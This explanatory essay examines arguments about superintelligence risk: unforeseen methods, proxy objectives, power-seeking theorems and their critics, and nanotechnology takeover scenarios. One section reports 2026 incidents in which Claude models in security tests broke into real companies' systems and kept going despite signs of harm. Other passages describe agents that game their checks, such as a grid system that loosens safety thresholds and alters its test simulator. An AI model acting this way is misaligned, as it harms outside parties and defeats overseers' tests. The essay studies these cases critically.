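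One reader of Yudkowsky's essay objected that even a thermostat lets you predict an outcome without predicting the steps, since you can know that the room will be at 20°C without knowing when the heating will come on. Surprising moves are not in themselves a sign of intelligence. A reader of *Expected Creative Surprises*, a related essay, observed that an opponent who moves at random will also surprise you, and that you can confidently expect to beat him.

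To predict the result, you have to know what the agent is trying to do and have good reason to think it can succeed. We know Kasparov's goal from the rules of chess and have his record as evidence that he can achieve it. A superintelligence would have no such record at first, and if its goal had emerged from training, its makers might not know exactly what the goal was.

Even a good prediction of this kind covers only the result. The visitor can be sure of reaching the airport without knowing whether her friend will run red lights on the way. She probably doesn't worry, because she assumes that he cares about other people on the road. The ministry cannot assume that its chemist cares about other people, so it would have to examine the chemist's plans.

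A text published by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit organisation concerned with risks from technology, argues that people who see a strange move by AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go better than any human, should usually conclude that they have misjudged the position, not that AlphaGo has blundered. An engineer who finds a strange step in a superintelligence's chemical design has a harder problem. Everyone agrees on what winning means in Go, but a step that serves the superintelligence's goal very well could still be bad for everyone else.

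### Noughts and crosses and the physical world

Extra intelligence is no advantage in noughts and crosses, because the game is so small. Players can fill the board's nine squares in at most 362,880 orders. People already know every option a superintelligence would have, as long as it can only mark squares.

*Rich domain*, an entry on the Alignment Forum, a website for AI alignment research, gives two conditions for a domain to be "rich" relative to human intelligence. It must have too many strategies, with too little pattern to them, for people to find all the best ones. It must also be hard to prove from the known rules that a given event is impossible. The entry places domains on a spectrum from noughts and crosses as pure logic, through chess and Go, to the internet and the real world. It ranks noughts and crosses *in the real world* above Go, because a real game takes place in a room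 with people in it. In Arbital's example, a program turns its own transistors into a radio, gets onto the internet and pays a bystander to punch its opponent. Layzell's circuits could only receive radio signals, but nobody had expected them to do that.

The physical world meets the condition about the number of strategies, since one corner of one chip has more settings than anyone could ever test. It less clearly meets the condition about proof, because physics rules some things out. Nielsen points out that even a superintelligence could not violate the laws of physics. An engineer can be certain, for example, that no design will produce a perpetual motion machine.

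These laws do not rule out many of the things people fear. Nielsen is not convinced that enormous destruction always requires an enormous source of energy. His example is Ice-9, an invented form of water in Kurt Vonnegut's novel *Cat's Cradle*. Ice-9 is solid at room temperature and turns any liquid water it touches into more Ice-9, so a single crystal could freeze the oceans without a large source of energy.

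Some people reply that if Ice-9 were possible, it would already have formed by chance. Nielsen accepts that this makes an accident unlikely, but it is little evidence about whether someone could design such a crystal. He also mentions a slower disaster of roughly this kind that did happen. About 2.4 billion years ago, some bacteria evolved a form of photosynthesis that released oxygen, which very likely poisoned much of the other life on Earth. All this shows only that a simple appeal to energy cannot rule out a similar danger, not that one exists for a superintelligence to find.

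The more intelligent side may still lose in a rich domain. *Superintelligence faces a no-win scenario* imagines a chess game in which the superintelligence has only its king and pawns, and a mediocre player with a full set of pieces could easily beat it. The essay also argues that intelligence often matters less as strategy games become more complex, because small errors grow and good data are scarce. This is a strong objection to the idea that a superintelligence could defeat anyone from any starting position. The complexity that hides a superintelligence's plan from people would also make the plan's effects harder for it to predict, so it might need to run experiments. But a system can do something unforeseen without an opponent, as Thompson's program did.

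*To what extent can humans forecast the impacts of superintelligent AGI?* suggests, in a passage that mentions power lines and wireless power, that a superintelligence's solution would probably be something humans had at least considered, even if they had had less success with it. This may often be true, but the ministry's list could still be incomplete, because people can overlook a well-known idea when they write a list for a particular machine. Engineers had understood radio for about a century before Layzell's experiment, and he had guarded against one kind of stray signal himself.

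### Nuclear fission and the explosives expert

The atomic bomb is an example of a physical possibility that an expert failed to foresee. Nielsen quotes Admiral William Leahy, the chief of staff of the US armed forces at the end of the Second World War, who called the project foolish. "The bomb will never go off," he said, "and I speak as an expert in explosives." He was neither ignorant nor stupid. He knew the navy's weapons well and had been a physics and chemistry instructor at its academy in Annapolis.

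Nielsen considers the atomic bomb implausible on its face. Someone brings together two inert pieces of material, each small enough for one person to carry, and they destroy a city. Nothing about ordinary explosives suggests that this could happen. To understand it, one has to know that splitting an atomic nucleus releases a great deal of energy and that each split can cause more than one other, so the number of splits grows exponentially. A committee of explosives experts listing dangerous materials in 1930 would have had no reason to include uranium.

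The example suggests that even experts in a neighbouring field may not suspect what matter can do. It does not show that a physical possibility could surprise everyone when it is used. Many physicists were right when Leahy was wrong, and the bomb took years of experiments and a vast industrial effort. People also have more reason to remember a sceptic who was wrong about a bomb than those who correctly doubted some other invention.

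### The persuasion paradoxes

The physicists Leo Szilard and Albert Einstein did not ask President Roosevelt to trust their intuition about nuclear weapons. As Nielsen notes, they told him which materials could undergo fission, why this could lead to an explosion, and what the government should do. Critics who doubt that superintelligence is an existential threat want an equally detailed account. Nielsen thinks this is a reasonable thing to ask for, but that three "persuasion paradoxes" make it hard to provide:

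1. The most direct way to make the case is to describe a detailed, workable path to human extinction, but anyone who did so would make extinction more likely.
2. A sufficiently strong argument would probably cause people to prevent the disaster. If someone in the early 1940s had shown convincingly that nuclear weapons would set the atmosphere on fire, people would have been much less likely to build them.
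3. If people can describe a path in detail, then by definition it does not take superhuman intelligence to find it.

Nielsen says these obstacles would exist even if the worry were "total baloney", and that they make it harder to argue for either side.

The danger of publishing a recipe is a good reason for public silence, but experts could still show their evidence to a few officials in private. The paradox about successful warnings is a weaker excuse for lacking evidence, because in Nielsen's other example, climate change, people have had decades to examine the argument while slowly acting on it. The point about superhuman intelligence is the most relevant to unforeseen means. It is true but has limits, since Nielsen observes that many solutions are hard to find and easy to check, so people could probably recognise some superhuman plans once they saw them.

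A sceptic could say that a baseless fear would look exactly the same. If every detailed scenario is too human to count, and believers expect there to be no scenario, then no evidence seems able to count against the threat. People could say of any new machine that it might do harm in some way nobody can conceive. On this view, governments should not base policy on an unspecified threat, because nobody can test it.

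The best reply is that the argument makes a general prediction, which people can test without knowing the method a superintelligence would use. Yudkowsky did not name any of Kasparov's moves when he predicted that Kasparov would win, but a loss would still have proved him wrong. The argument predicts that a search judged by its results will often depart from what its designers had in mind, even after they have closed every loophole they know of. To test this, researchers could give increasingly capable systems practical tasks and lists of forbidden methods, after the overseers had written down every method they expected. If the systems hardly ever succeeded by a method missing from both lists, even as they became more capable and the tasks more open-ended, that would be strong evidence against the argument.

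This reply leaves open whether a catastrophe is likely. Such tests could show that unforeseen methods are common, but not that a disastrous one exists for a superintelligence to find. Nielsen suspects that one does, and he describes this as his intuition.

### AI models that left their tests in 2026

Security tests that went wrong provide some evidence from current AI systems. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) examines four incidents in which Anthropic's Claude models broke into real outside systems. In each exercise, the model had to retrieve a secret piece of information from a target computer. The instructions described a simulation with no internet access and did not state which systems were part of the exercise, but a configuration error had left the internet open.

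In the incident that worried Anthropic most, Claude Mythos 5 put a malicious package in a public software repository, and 15 systems installed it. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised its target was a real company but assumed the company was part of the exercise, partly because it shared the fictional target's name. An internal research model investigated whether the internet it had reached was real and wrongly concluded that it was a replica. The model stopped when it realised its mistake, but in most reruns it carried on. Anthropic has studied the fourth incident, which involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6, in less depth.

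Anthropic first reported three of these incidents in July, in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, and regarded them as closer to operational failures. The models had apparently attacked real targets that they mistook for simulated ones. By September, Anthropic thought it had relied too much on what the models wrote about their own beliefs. It now faulted them for biased reasoning (interpreting evidence in whatever way justified continuing) and recklessness (pursuing the task even when this could do harm).

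To test the earlier explanation, researchers restarted Mythos 5 from points in the original record and added clearer signs that the systems were real. The model became more likely to acknowledge that it might cause harm, but its actions hardly changed. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic found no single cause, but concluded that leaving out some training exercises had probably contributed, including impossible tasks that rewarded the model for accepting failure.

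The incidents fit the argument about searching quite well. The people who ran the exercises pictured a closed environment, but it was open, and the models used the opening. Anthropic had never tested its models on a security exercise that gave mixed signals about what was real and had no intended solution within its limits. Unlike Thompson's program, which evolved circuits with no information about what people would object to, Mythos 5 could state that its actions might cause harm and still carry on. Knowing what people want may therefore not be enough to keep a system to methods they would accept.

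The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts* mainly blames the supply chain for these tests, because the same outside partner built all four exercises. Anthropic agrees that proper isolation would have prevented the incidents. However, a configuration error cannot explain a separate case described in Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). In that case, the UK AI Security Institute had deliberately given Mythos 5 internet access, and the model still took unauthorised actions.

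When Anthropic recreated the situation in a simulation, Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Claude Mythos 5.1. The two newer models took such actions only after stating that their surroundings were simulated, which this time was true, so it is hard to know how they would behave in a real system.

The models in these incidents used only digital methods, of a kind security specialists already knew. The incidents are evidence about whether AI models stay within the limits their testers have in mind, but not about whether a system could discover new chemistry or physics. Anthropic found no sign that the models had any goal beyond the exercise or tried to hide what they were doing. The companies the models broke into had no part in the exercise and were simply within reach.

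## Why an ordinary goal could lead to harm to people

The AI models that broke into real companies' systems in 2026 had no quarrel with those companies. Many researchers fear that a superintelligence would harm people in much the same way on a far larger scale, while pursuing some unremarkable goal such as ending a disease. Their argument has four premises:

1. A system at any level of intelligence could have almost any final goal.
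2. The goal a system gets from its training will probably leave out some things that people value.
3. Most final goals are easier to achieve with more resources, and if nobody switches the system off.
4. People and a superintelligence would draw on the same matter, energy and land.

If all four are true, a superintelligence with an ordinary goal could have a reason to take things that people need, and perhaps no reason to hold back. *The Problem* (2024), a statement by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a US non-profit, draws the much stronger conclusion that human extinction is the expected outcome of building superintelligence with anything like current methods.

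### Intelligence and final goals

Bostrom named the first premise the orthogonality thesis because it treats intelligence and goals as independent, like two directions at right angles. Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, illustrates it with an arbitrarily intelligent AI whose only goal is to make paperclips, dance the Macarena or reshape the Earth into a tetrahedron. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, writes that being very good at finding means to its ends does not guarantee that a system cares about human welfare or morality, or that it dislikes having power.

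Chess programs make the orthogonality thesis plausible. The search that finds the best move will find the worst one if somebody reverses the sign of the score, and losing quickly takes skill when the opponent is also trying to lose.

But the orthogonality thesis is about which goals are possible, and it implies very little about which are likely. Hardly anyone trains a chess program to lose, for example. Gallow points out that a system trained for a particular task seems more likely to want to do that task than to want any of the countless other things it could.

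This is a good objection to the view that a superintelligence would have a random goal. It is weaker against the argument about ordinary goals, which uses the thesis only to reject the hope that enough intelligence would make a system good. An AI chemist that sincerely wants to end a disease could still be dangerous if that is all it wants.

### What training leaves out

*Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad, 2026) quotes a passage in which Stuart Russell imagines a superintelligence whose owners ask it to cure cancer as quickly as possible. Within hours, the system has read the medical literature and thought of millions of untested compounds. Within weeks, it has given every living person tumours, because this is the fastest way to run trials of the compounds. The owners chose a good goal but left out the welfare of the people in the trials.

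More careful owners might have included it, but they would probably have left out something else. Contracts between people have the same problem, since it is impractical to write down what should happen in every situation. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018) makes this comparison and argues that it is routinely impossible to specify perfectly what people want. Engineers do not know how to teach a system to recognise some things people care about, and cannot build a workable reward for other things.

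A system can also learn the wrong goal from a reasonable reward. Thorstad describes an agent that learned to open chests with keys but came to value the keys themselves. Where keys were plentiful, it collected them and ignored the chests. Another agent, rewarded for having few visibly dry tomatoes, learned to put a bucket over its head so that it couldn't see the dry ones.

Thorstad accepts that such things happen but doubts that they support the fear of catastrophe. Many of the examples involve very simple systems. Misalignment also comes in degrees, and a system that cared slightly too much about people drinking green tea would be misaligned but harmless. A catastrophe would require a goal so wrong that the system would accept the ruin of humanity to achieve it. It therefore matters how much harm a small omission in the goal can do.

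### A theorem about omitted values

In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) studied this question with a mathematical model. They describe the world by L quantities, called attributes, and a person's utility rises with each of them. Resources are limited, so once they are fully used, more of one attribute means less of another. A robot is given a proxy objective that depends on only J of the attributes, where J is less than L, and it maximizes that proxy.

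Their first theorem is that if the world settles into a final state, every attribute missing from the proxy ends up at its lowest possible level. Suppose a missing attribute is still above its minimum. The robot can score higher by reducing it a little and spending the freed resources on an attribute the proxy includes, so the state is not final. The robot's only reason to reduce the missing attribute is to free those resources.

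The lowest possible level might be tolerable. The second theorem gives conditions under which it is not, and the person ends up worse off than any level you care to name:

- The possible worlds that are at least as good as any given level must form a bounded set. Roughly, if you change the world far enough in any direction, it becomes either impossible or bad.
- At least one of the missing attributes must be able to fall far enough.

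If the first condition holds, this happens with every proxy that leaves out an attribute. Otherwise, there is at least one proxy for which the loss is not guaranteed.

The theorem also assumes that the proxy never changes, that it gives the missing attributes no weight, and that the robot pursues it to the limit.

### Four goods and a budget of 100

Suppose a town divides a budget of 100 between medicine, food, clean water and housing, and each good is worth the square root of the amount spent on it. If the town spends 25 on each good, each is worth 5 and the total is 20. This is the highest possible total, because each extra unit spent on a good adds less value than the one before.

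The town then hands the budget to a machine whose proxy counts only medicine and food. The proxy is 10 at the equal split. The machine raises it by moving money out of water and housing until medicine and food have 50 each. The proxy is now about 14.1, and so is the true value, because water and housing no longer add anything.

The table compares this with a town where each good is worth the natural logarithm of its amount.

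| Medicine, food, water, housing | Proxy (square root) | True value (square root) | Proxy (logarithm) | True value (logarithm) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25, 25, 25, 25 | 10 | 20 | 6.4 | 12.9 |
| 49, 49, 1, 1 | 14 | 16 | 7.8 | 7.8 |
| 49.99, 49.99, 0.01, 0.01 | 14.1 | 14.3 | 7.8 | −1.4 |
| Approaching 50, 50, 0, 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 | 7.8 | falls without limit |

With square roots, the town loses at most about 30% of its value. With logarithms, every halving of the water supply removes the same amount of value, so the loss has no limit. Between the second and third rows, the machine gains 0.04 on its proxy while the town's value falls by more than 9.

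If each good were worth the amount spent on it, the true value would be 100 however the town divided the money, and the machine would do no harm. The shape of the value function therefore determines whether an omission is harmless, damaging or disastrous. A logarithm seems the better model for things people need to stay alive, because no amount of medicine makes up for having no water. A square root may be a better model for things people would miss but could live without.

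It also matters a great deal that the proxy gives water and housing no weight. Suppose it gave each of them a tenth of the weight it gives each of the other goods. With logarithms, the machine would then spend about 4.5 on each of them, and the true value would fall from 12.9 to 10.7, which is bad but far from a disaster. If the machine also made the town more than five and a half times richer, everyone would have more of all four goods than before, whereas no amount of growth would help if the weight were zero.

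I think the argument for catastrophe has a serious weakness, because training might produce goals that undervalue many things but completely ignore few of them. But a superintelligence might affect things that never came up in training, including by physical means nobody foresaw, and its training may have given it no reason to care about those things.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell suggest two remedies. The robot could leave everything outside its proxy unchanged, although they admit this is hard with a large and unknown set of attributes. Alternatively, people could keep updating the proxy to cover whatever matters most at the time. This works if the robot does not waste resources, changes the world slowly enough for people to react, and lets people change its goal.

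### How much a safe goal would have to contain

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, reach a similar conclusion by asking how much information about people's wishes a safe goal would need. They consider fixed goals that judge only outcomes, whether engineers write them by hand or a system learns them from human feedback. Their main result has the form:

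information in the goal ≥ (1 / p) × D

Here *p* is a capable agent's average chance of bringing about the outcome that is easiest to reach. *D* is larger when the results of pursuing an arbitrary goal fall further below the safety threshold, and it roughly tracks the number of bits needed to pick out one safe outcome. The formula includes *p* because any single outcome may turn out to be impossible, so the goal must in effect list many alternatives. Marklund and colleagues suggest that describing one outcome in full might take terabytes, and that the list might need millions or billions of entries.

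One example is an AI system that maintains the software for an electricity grid. Its score depends on having few outages and on the software passing tests in a simulator. Most outages are protective shutdowns that sensors trigger, so the system loosens the safety thresholds, then alters the simulator so that the software still passes. Engineers could forbid both tricks once they knew about them, but there are too many others to list. Causing a catastrophe takes competence, since a system that did nothing, or acted at random, would probably leave the grid much as it was.

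The theorem assumes that knowing how good one outcome is tells you nothing about any other. Real preferences don't work this way, since anyone who dislikes a blackout on Monday will also dislike one on Tuesday. Marklund and colleagues therefore extend the result to groups of similar outcomes, where one judgement covers each group. They argue that the list would still be very long, but their argument assumes that an agent can reach either every outcome in a group or none of them. A broad group such as "the lights stay on and nobody gets hurt" would nearly always contain an outcome the agent could achieve, so *p* would be close to 1 and the long list would be unnecessary. The theorem is a warning mainly about systems that generalise badly from what people tell them.

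### Whether it would understand what people meant

Many people's first reaction to the cancer story is that a superintelligence could not be so stupid, because it would obviously know that nobody wanted tumours.

*On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (Turner, 2022) argues that a superintelligence might well know that people would object to its plan and still not change it. If its goal is to maximise the chance of finding a cure, knowing that people would object is useful mainly for predicting when they will try to interfere.

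Thorstad has a better version of the objection. He asked GPT-4o, a language model made by OpenAI, to answer as if it were a superintelligence whose sole aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible. Its answer listed sensible strategies. When he asked whether it would consider giving everyone tumours, its reply was no, on moral grounds. Thorstad concludes that we cannot assume a superintelligence would need its goals stated as a crude formula, because today's models already handle incomplete instructions well.

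Turner's reply applies best to a system whose goal is a fixed formula, separate from its knowledge of people. A language model has to use that knowledge to interpret a request, so a disaster caused by taking the request too literally, as in the cancer example, seems less likely than it did when Russell wrote.

Still, answering a question about tumours is easy, because the model gives up nothing by refusing. Stopping in the middle of a task is harder, as Claude Mythos 5 showed in Anthropic's reruns of its security incidents. People often do things they know to be wrong, and a model may likewise learn what people value without learning to put it ahead of finishing the task.

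### Why most goals favour resources and survival

The third premise is usually called instrumental convergence. Bostrom lists instrumental goals that would serve many different final goals, including survival, keeping the same final goal, greater intelligence, better technology and more resources. Russell observed that even a robot whose only goal is to fetch coffee has a reason to avoid being destroyed, because it could not then fetch the coffee.

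*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) formalizes part of this idea. It uses Markov decision processes, in which an agent moves between a finite number of states and collects a reward in each. A discount rate, γ, sets how much later rewards count. An optimal policy is a rule for choosing actions that earns the most total reward after discounting.

In the paper's main example, an agent can enter a room on the left, enter a room on the right, or shut down, a state it can never leave. The room on the right offers everything the left one does, plus one more place to stay. To determine what "most" reward functions favour, the paper compares every possible way of shuffling a given set of rewards among the states. For any such set, going right is optimal in at least as many of these shuffles as going left, and going left in at least as many as shutting down.

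The reason is mostly that shutdown is only one of many possible outcomes. Suppose an agent cares only about its final state, which can be shutdown or any of nine others. If all ten states have different rewards, shutdown is the best choice in only one-tenth of the possible ways to assign those rewards to the states.

Turner and colleagues define the power of a state, *s*, as the agent's average ability to achieve different goals from there:

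power(s) = ((1 − γ) / γ) × average of (V(s) − R(s))

*V(s)* is the most total reward the agent can get starting from *s*, and *R(s)* is the reward for starting there, which the agent can no longer influence. The average is over possible reward functions. If rewards are random numbers between 0 and 1, the shutdown state has a power of 1/2, the average of one random number. In the right-hand room, the agent can choose between two places to stay, so a state there has a power of 2/3, the average of the larger of two random numbers.

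They proved this for optimal policies in known, finite environments, and made no claim about when real AI systems might seek power on a large scale. They also conjectured that such agents would tend to gather resources at the expense of others. Turner's thesis extends the results to many non-optimal decision procedures, and finds that a larger share of possible goals leads to power-seeking when more power is at stake.

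### What the critics accept and reject

Thorstad separates three easily confused claims: that power would be useful for many goals, that many agents would pursue it, and that many agents would pursue it to the point of permanently disempowering humanity. Money would help him with many of his own goals, but he says he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law. The theorems are about keeping options open and avoiding shutdown, and an agent could do both without taking over the world.

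I think Thorstad's most damaging objection is that the result depends heavily on how the modeller divides up the world. He replaces the single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states that the agent can move around in but never leave. It might count one sheep in one state and two in another. If Dreamland is large enough, the same counting argument implies that most agents would choose to go there, and the danger would be easy to fix. It is more plausible that a sensible agent would see all these states as nearly the same, but in that case the number of states was never a good guide to what agents would do.

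Thorstad's other main objection is about shuffling the rewards. Someone who likes helping an old lady across the road and hates the idea of robbing her could, on paper, have had the opposite values, but it doesn't follow that the old lady narrowly escaped being robbed. Adding blackmail and murder to the list of things this person might have done means that most shuffles will favour a crime, but it doesn't make the person more likely to commit one. Thorstad thinks that a superintelligence with a decent capacity for moral learning and reasonable training would be in a similar position. The two sides' underlying disagreement is about whether training is that reliable, and the theorems cannot settle it because they do not model training.

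Gallow assumes for the sake of argument that an agent's goals are random, and finds that it would lean towards choices that leave less to chance, towards keeping its present desires, and towards having more choices later. He finds no general tendency to seek survival, resources or better technology. For example, an agent that wants only to bring you a quart of milk as soon as possible has no reason to hoard resources first, because that would delay the milk. The three tendencies he does find can be weak. In one illustration with three options, the agent is 38% likely to choose the one that leaves least to chance, and 33% and 29% likely to choose the others.

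However, the random desires Gallow considers have no pattern. You can't predict how much an agent would like a world with 1,001 paperclips from how much it likes one with 1,000. Goals that people would train into a machine are much more orderly, and resources are useful largely because they let an agent make more of the kind of thing it wants. His result is therefore a good answer to arguments from random goals, but a weaker one to worries about ordinary goals.

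Other philosophers question different parts of the claim. *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, co-written by Helena Ward and Jen Semler, argues that instrumental rationality does not require an agent to preserve its goals, whereas Gallow accepts a tendency toward goal preservation. *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence* argues that Bostrom's case needs an account of what it means to "promote" a goal, and criticizes two existing accounts.

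Tarsney is more sympathetic. He treats an agent as more powerful when it can bring about a wider range of probabilities over outcomes. If one position widens that range in every direction, an agent that maximises expected utility will almost certainly prefer it, whatever its goals, unless the agent is indifferent between all outcomes. But real options usually open some possibilities and close others, and Tarsney proves that no measure of power can rank all such options in a way that predicts what agents with unknown goals will choose.

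Which of two options gives an agent more power can depend on the agent's goals. Suppose there are four possible outcomes. The first option lets the agent rule out any one of them and leaves the other three equally likely. The second lets it raise the chance of any one outcome to 1/2 and leaves each of the others at 1/6. An agent that only wants to avoid one outcome will choose the first option, which guarantees success, while the second gives it a 5/6 chance. An agent that wants only one of the four will choose the second, because its chance of success is 1/2 instead of 1/3.

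This problem largely disappears if an agent has a good chance of gaining near-absolute power, the ability to bring about almost any outcome with near certainty. Most agents that maximise expected utility would have reason to seek such power, unless their goals were already being met very well or the attempt would sacrifice too much of what they value. In a world with many strong competitors, Tarsney thinks instrumental convergence might be of fairly little use for predicting what an agent will do. So the premise is most convincing for a system that could gain overwhelming physical power, and whether any system could is a separate question.

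### Systems without one fixed goal

These theorems all describe agents that maximise something, and it is not obvious that current language models do. A model can write a poem, refuse a request and correct a spreadsheet, and it is hard to name a single quantity that it is maximising across these tasks. Gallow asks why a system that plays chess or manages your finances has to want anything.

Turner himself has since argued that trained policies do not optimise reward, as *The Veto Variable* (2026) notes. Reward changes a system's habits during training, but the system need not end up seeking reward. The same paper describes a formal argument by Krakovna and Kramár that an agent that learns a goal compatible with its training is likely to avoid shutdown in a new situation. Their argument assumes that the agent has learned a goal. It is not yet known whether today's most advanced models represent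 shutdown as something to avoid.

This objection is strong against applying the theorems directly to a chatbot, but weaker as a prediction about superintelligence. Tarsney points out that people can build a language model into an agent that makes a plan, carries it out and adjusts it along the way. Such agents, he notes, could be enormously valuable because they can replace human labour. MIRI also expects a superintelligence to pursue goals.

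Marklund and colleagues give another reason to expect this. Their theorem does not apply to systems trained to imitate people, which are judged on their actions and not on the results. But nobody knows how to cure cancer, so a system has no cure to imitate. Developers will be tempted to reward results when they want something that people cannot do themselves. They often limit how far this training can move a language model from its earlier behaviour, which makes the model safer but also limits what it can achieve. The health ministry would want its chemist to differ most from today's imitators in the area where it knew more than people did.

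A system can also do harm without maximising anything, just by persisting with a task and giving too little weight to whoever is in the way. The 2026 security incidents fit this description.

### Matter, energy and land

In his best-known line on the subject, which Gallow quotes, Eliezer Yudkowsky says that an AI could harm people without any feelings about them, because it had another use for their atoms. The argument is more convincing when applied to the resources people live on, since human bodies are a poor source of raw materials. A field covered with solar panels cannot grow wheat, and a river that cools a data centre may be too warm for fish.

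AI pioneer Marvin Minsky imagined a machine that turned the whole planet into computers to prove the Riemann hypothesis. AI solved the problem in 2026, as Landymore reports, and nothing like that happened. This is evidence against the idea that an AI working on a hard problem will always seek unlimited resources, but we can infer little from it about a system capable of taking over the planet.

One person's power does not always come at another's expense. Tarsney imagines friends ordering a pizza who all want mushrooms and green peppers but would go along with any other suggestion, so each of them has complete power over the pizza. He thinks power plausibly becomes at least partly competitive when agents want different things and will not defer to one another. A superintelligence whose goal left out something people needed would be in this position, at least when that thing was scarce.

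A superintelligence might still prefer to trade with people. According to the principle of comparative advantage, two parties can gain from trade even if one of them is better at producing everything. A superintelligence could leave some jobs to people and spend its own time on others. Gallow also suggests, as Thorstad reports, that disempowering people might reduce an agent's options, because it would have fewer agents to interact with.

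Comparative advantage makes trading better than leaving each other alone, but not necessarily better than theft. Suppose a family on a hectare of land can produce goods worth 1 unit to the system each year, while the system could use the same hectare to produce 10 units. The system gets at most 1 unit a year by trading and 10 by taking the land, so trade protects the family only if taking the land would make the system lose more than 9 units a year.

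The system could also get energy and matter from beyond the Earth. The Earth receives less than one two-billionth of the Sun's light, and the rest of the solar system contains far more matter than people will ever use. Leaving people the Earth would mean giving up only a tiny share of these resources, so giving people even a little weight could be enough for the system to spare it, just as a small weight saved the town's water supply once the budget grew. A system that gave people no weight would have no reason to spare the Earth just because there were more resources in space. It would also start on the Earth, and would need the Earth's factories, metals and electricity to leave.

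People would be in the strongest position to bargain during this early period, while the system still depended on their work.

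## Molecular nanotechnology as the standard example

A superintelligence that could build and run its own factories would no longer depend on people. Molecular nanotechnology might let it do this quickly and with common materials, which is one reason it appears in so many accounts of AI takeover. Another is that engineers had already done many of the calculations. Nintil's *Set Sail For Fail?* quotes "AGI Ruin", a 2022 essay in which Eliezer Yudkowsky says he usually picks nanotechnology because people have analysed in fair detail the minimum it could achieve.

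### From Feynman to "AGI Ruin"

The idea is older than the worry about AI. In a 1959 lecture, "There's Plenty of Room at the Bottom", the physicist Richard Feynman imagined factories that build smaller factories, and so on down to machines that handle atoms. He also estimated that all the books in the world contain roughly 10^15 bits. At 100 atoms per bit, storing them would take 10^17 atoms, which would fit in a cube roughly an eighth of a millimetre wide. *Nanotechnology and Protein Synthesis*, an online supplement to Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, points out that Feynman knew his estimate was conservative, because DNA uses only about 50 atoms per bit. Later writers on nanotechnology have mostly argued as he did, from what exists in nature to what engineers might build.

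Eric Drexler turned the idea into a research programme. Writing in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, Drexler (1981) argued that the molecular machines in living cells show that artificial ones are feasible. He thought engineers could start with proteins. Predicting how a natural protein folds was very hard, but an engineer needs only to find some protein that folds reliably into a useful shape.

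Drexler's *Engines of Creation* (1986, later reissued as *Engines of Creation 2.0*) describes protein machines as lumpy and unusually flexible, like a few small marbles glued together. Drexler hoped that these machines would help to build stiffer and more precise ones, which he called assemblers. He also called replicating assemblers and thinking machines "basic threats to people and to life on Earth". His technical book *Nanosystems* (1992) provides calculations for desktop factories that could make large objects, including more factories. He chose designs because they were easy to analyse, such as a computer that works by sliding rods and a gear of about 3,500 atoms.

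Yudkowsky (2008), in *Artificial intelligence as a positive and negative factor in global risk*, considered what an AI could do with molecular nanotechnology. If it thought much faster than people, it could win before anyone had decided to act. He was equally struck by the possible benefits. A friendly AI with this technology could presumably solve any problem that can be solved by moving atoms or thinking creatively, and he suggested that curing cancer might be just a special case of making cells programmable.

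Bostrom (2009) listed AI and molecular nanotechnology separately, as possible sources of this century's worst risks. His 2014 book *Superintelligence* combined them in a takeover scenario with four stages: researchers build an AI that can improve itself, it becomes superintelligent, it prepares in secret, and then it acts openly. Bostrom used nanotechnology to illustrate the later stages but warned readers not to dwell on the details, since a superintelligence could probably think of a better plan than any human author.

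Different versions of the example share an outline. A superintelligence uses its knowledge of chemistry to design simple molecular machines and gets people to make the first ones. Those machines build better machines, which eventually produce whatever the system needs, including more of themselves. In "AGI Ruin", Yudkowsky calls his version a lower bound, meaning that a sufficiently powerful system could do at least this well and would probably do better.

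### Decisive strategic advantage

By the end of this scenario, the system has what Bostrom calls a decisive strategic advantage, a lead in power large enough to let its holder overrule everyone else. The idea that molecular manufacturing could confer such power does not depend on AI. Drexler wrote in 2003 that, in a competitive world, failing to develop the technology would be equivalent to disarming unilaterally.

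A new technology gives its holder this kind of advantage only if it is powerful enough and arrives early enough. The second condition is easy to write down:

time to design the machines + time to multiply them < time until others can match or stop them

A country that invented a superb weapon a week before its rivals would gain little if the weapon took a year to produce. Yudkowsky and Soares think that a lead of a few months could be enough with nanotechnology, because machines that copy themselves make production fast. They also expect design to be fast, since they think it can be done mostly by reasoning.

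A superintelligence that develops molecular nanotechnology may still not gain a decisive advantage, because rivals may be close behind and people may notice what is happening. A decisive advantage also requires that only one party hold the technology. If a thousand superintelligences with different goals all develop it in the same month, none of them has a decisive advantage, although people might be no safer. The holder could also be a government with an obedient system, in which case the takeover would be by humans.

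### Fat fingers and sticky fingers

The best-known argument that molecular assemblers cannot work came from Richard Smalley, who shared the 1996 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for the discovery of fullerenes, which are hollow cages of carbon. In *Scientific American* in 2001, he raised two objections to a robot arm that places atoms one at a time. He called the first the "fat fingers" problem. A chemical reaction involves several atoms at once, because changing one bond disturbs the neighbouring ones. Complete control would require a finger for each atom, but the fingers are themselves made of atoms and would not all fit into a space about a nanometre across. The second was the "sticky fingers" problem, in which an atom bonds to the finger carrying it and the arm cannot release it.

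Drexler answered with an open letter in April 2003, according to the Foresight Institute, which he co-founded. *Drexler and Smalley make the case for and against 'molecular assemblers'* (Baum, 2003), published in *Chemical & Engineering News*, contains that letter and three others. Drexler said he had never proposed fingers. His machines would bring together whole reactive molecules, whose atoms would stay in place because they were already bonded to one another. Enzymes and ribosomes do precise chemistry without fingers, he argued, so a machine could too.

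Smalley accepted Drexler's point about enzymes but replied that they work in water and so cannot make anything that is unstable in water. Living things have never made a silicon crystal, steel or aluminium. An assembler that contained something like an enzyme could therefore build little beyond the materials of biology. If it worked without water, it would need a chemistry that nobody had discovered, and Smalley asked Drexler to describe it.

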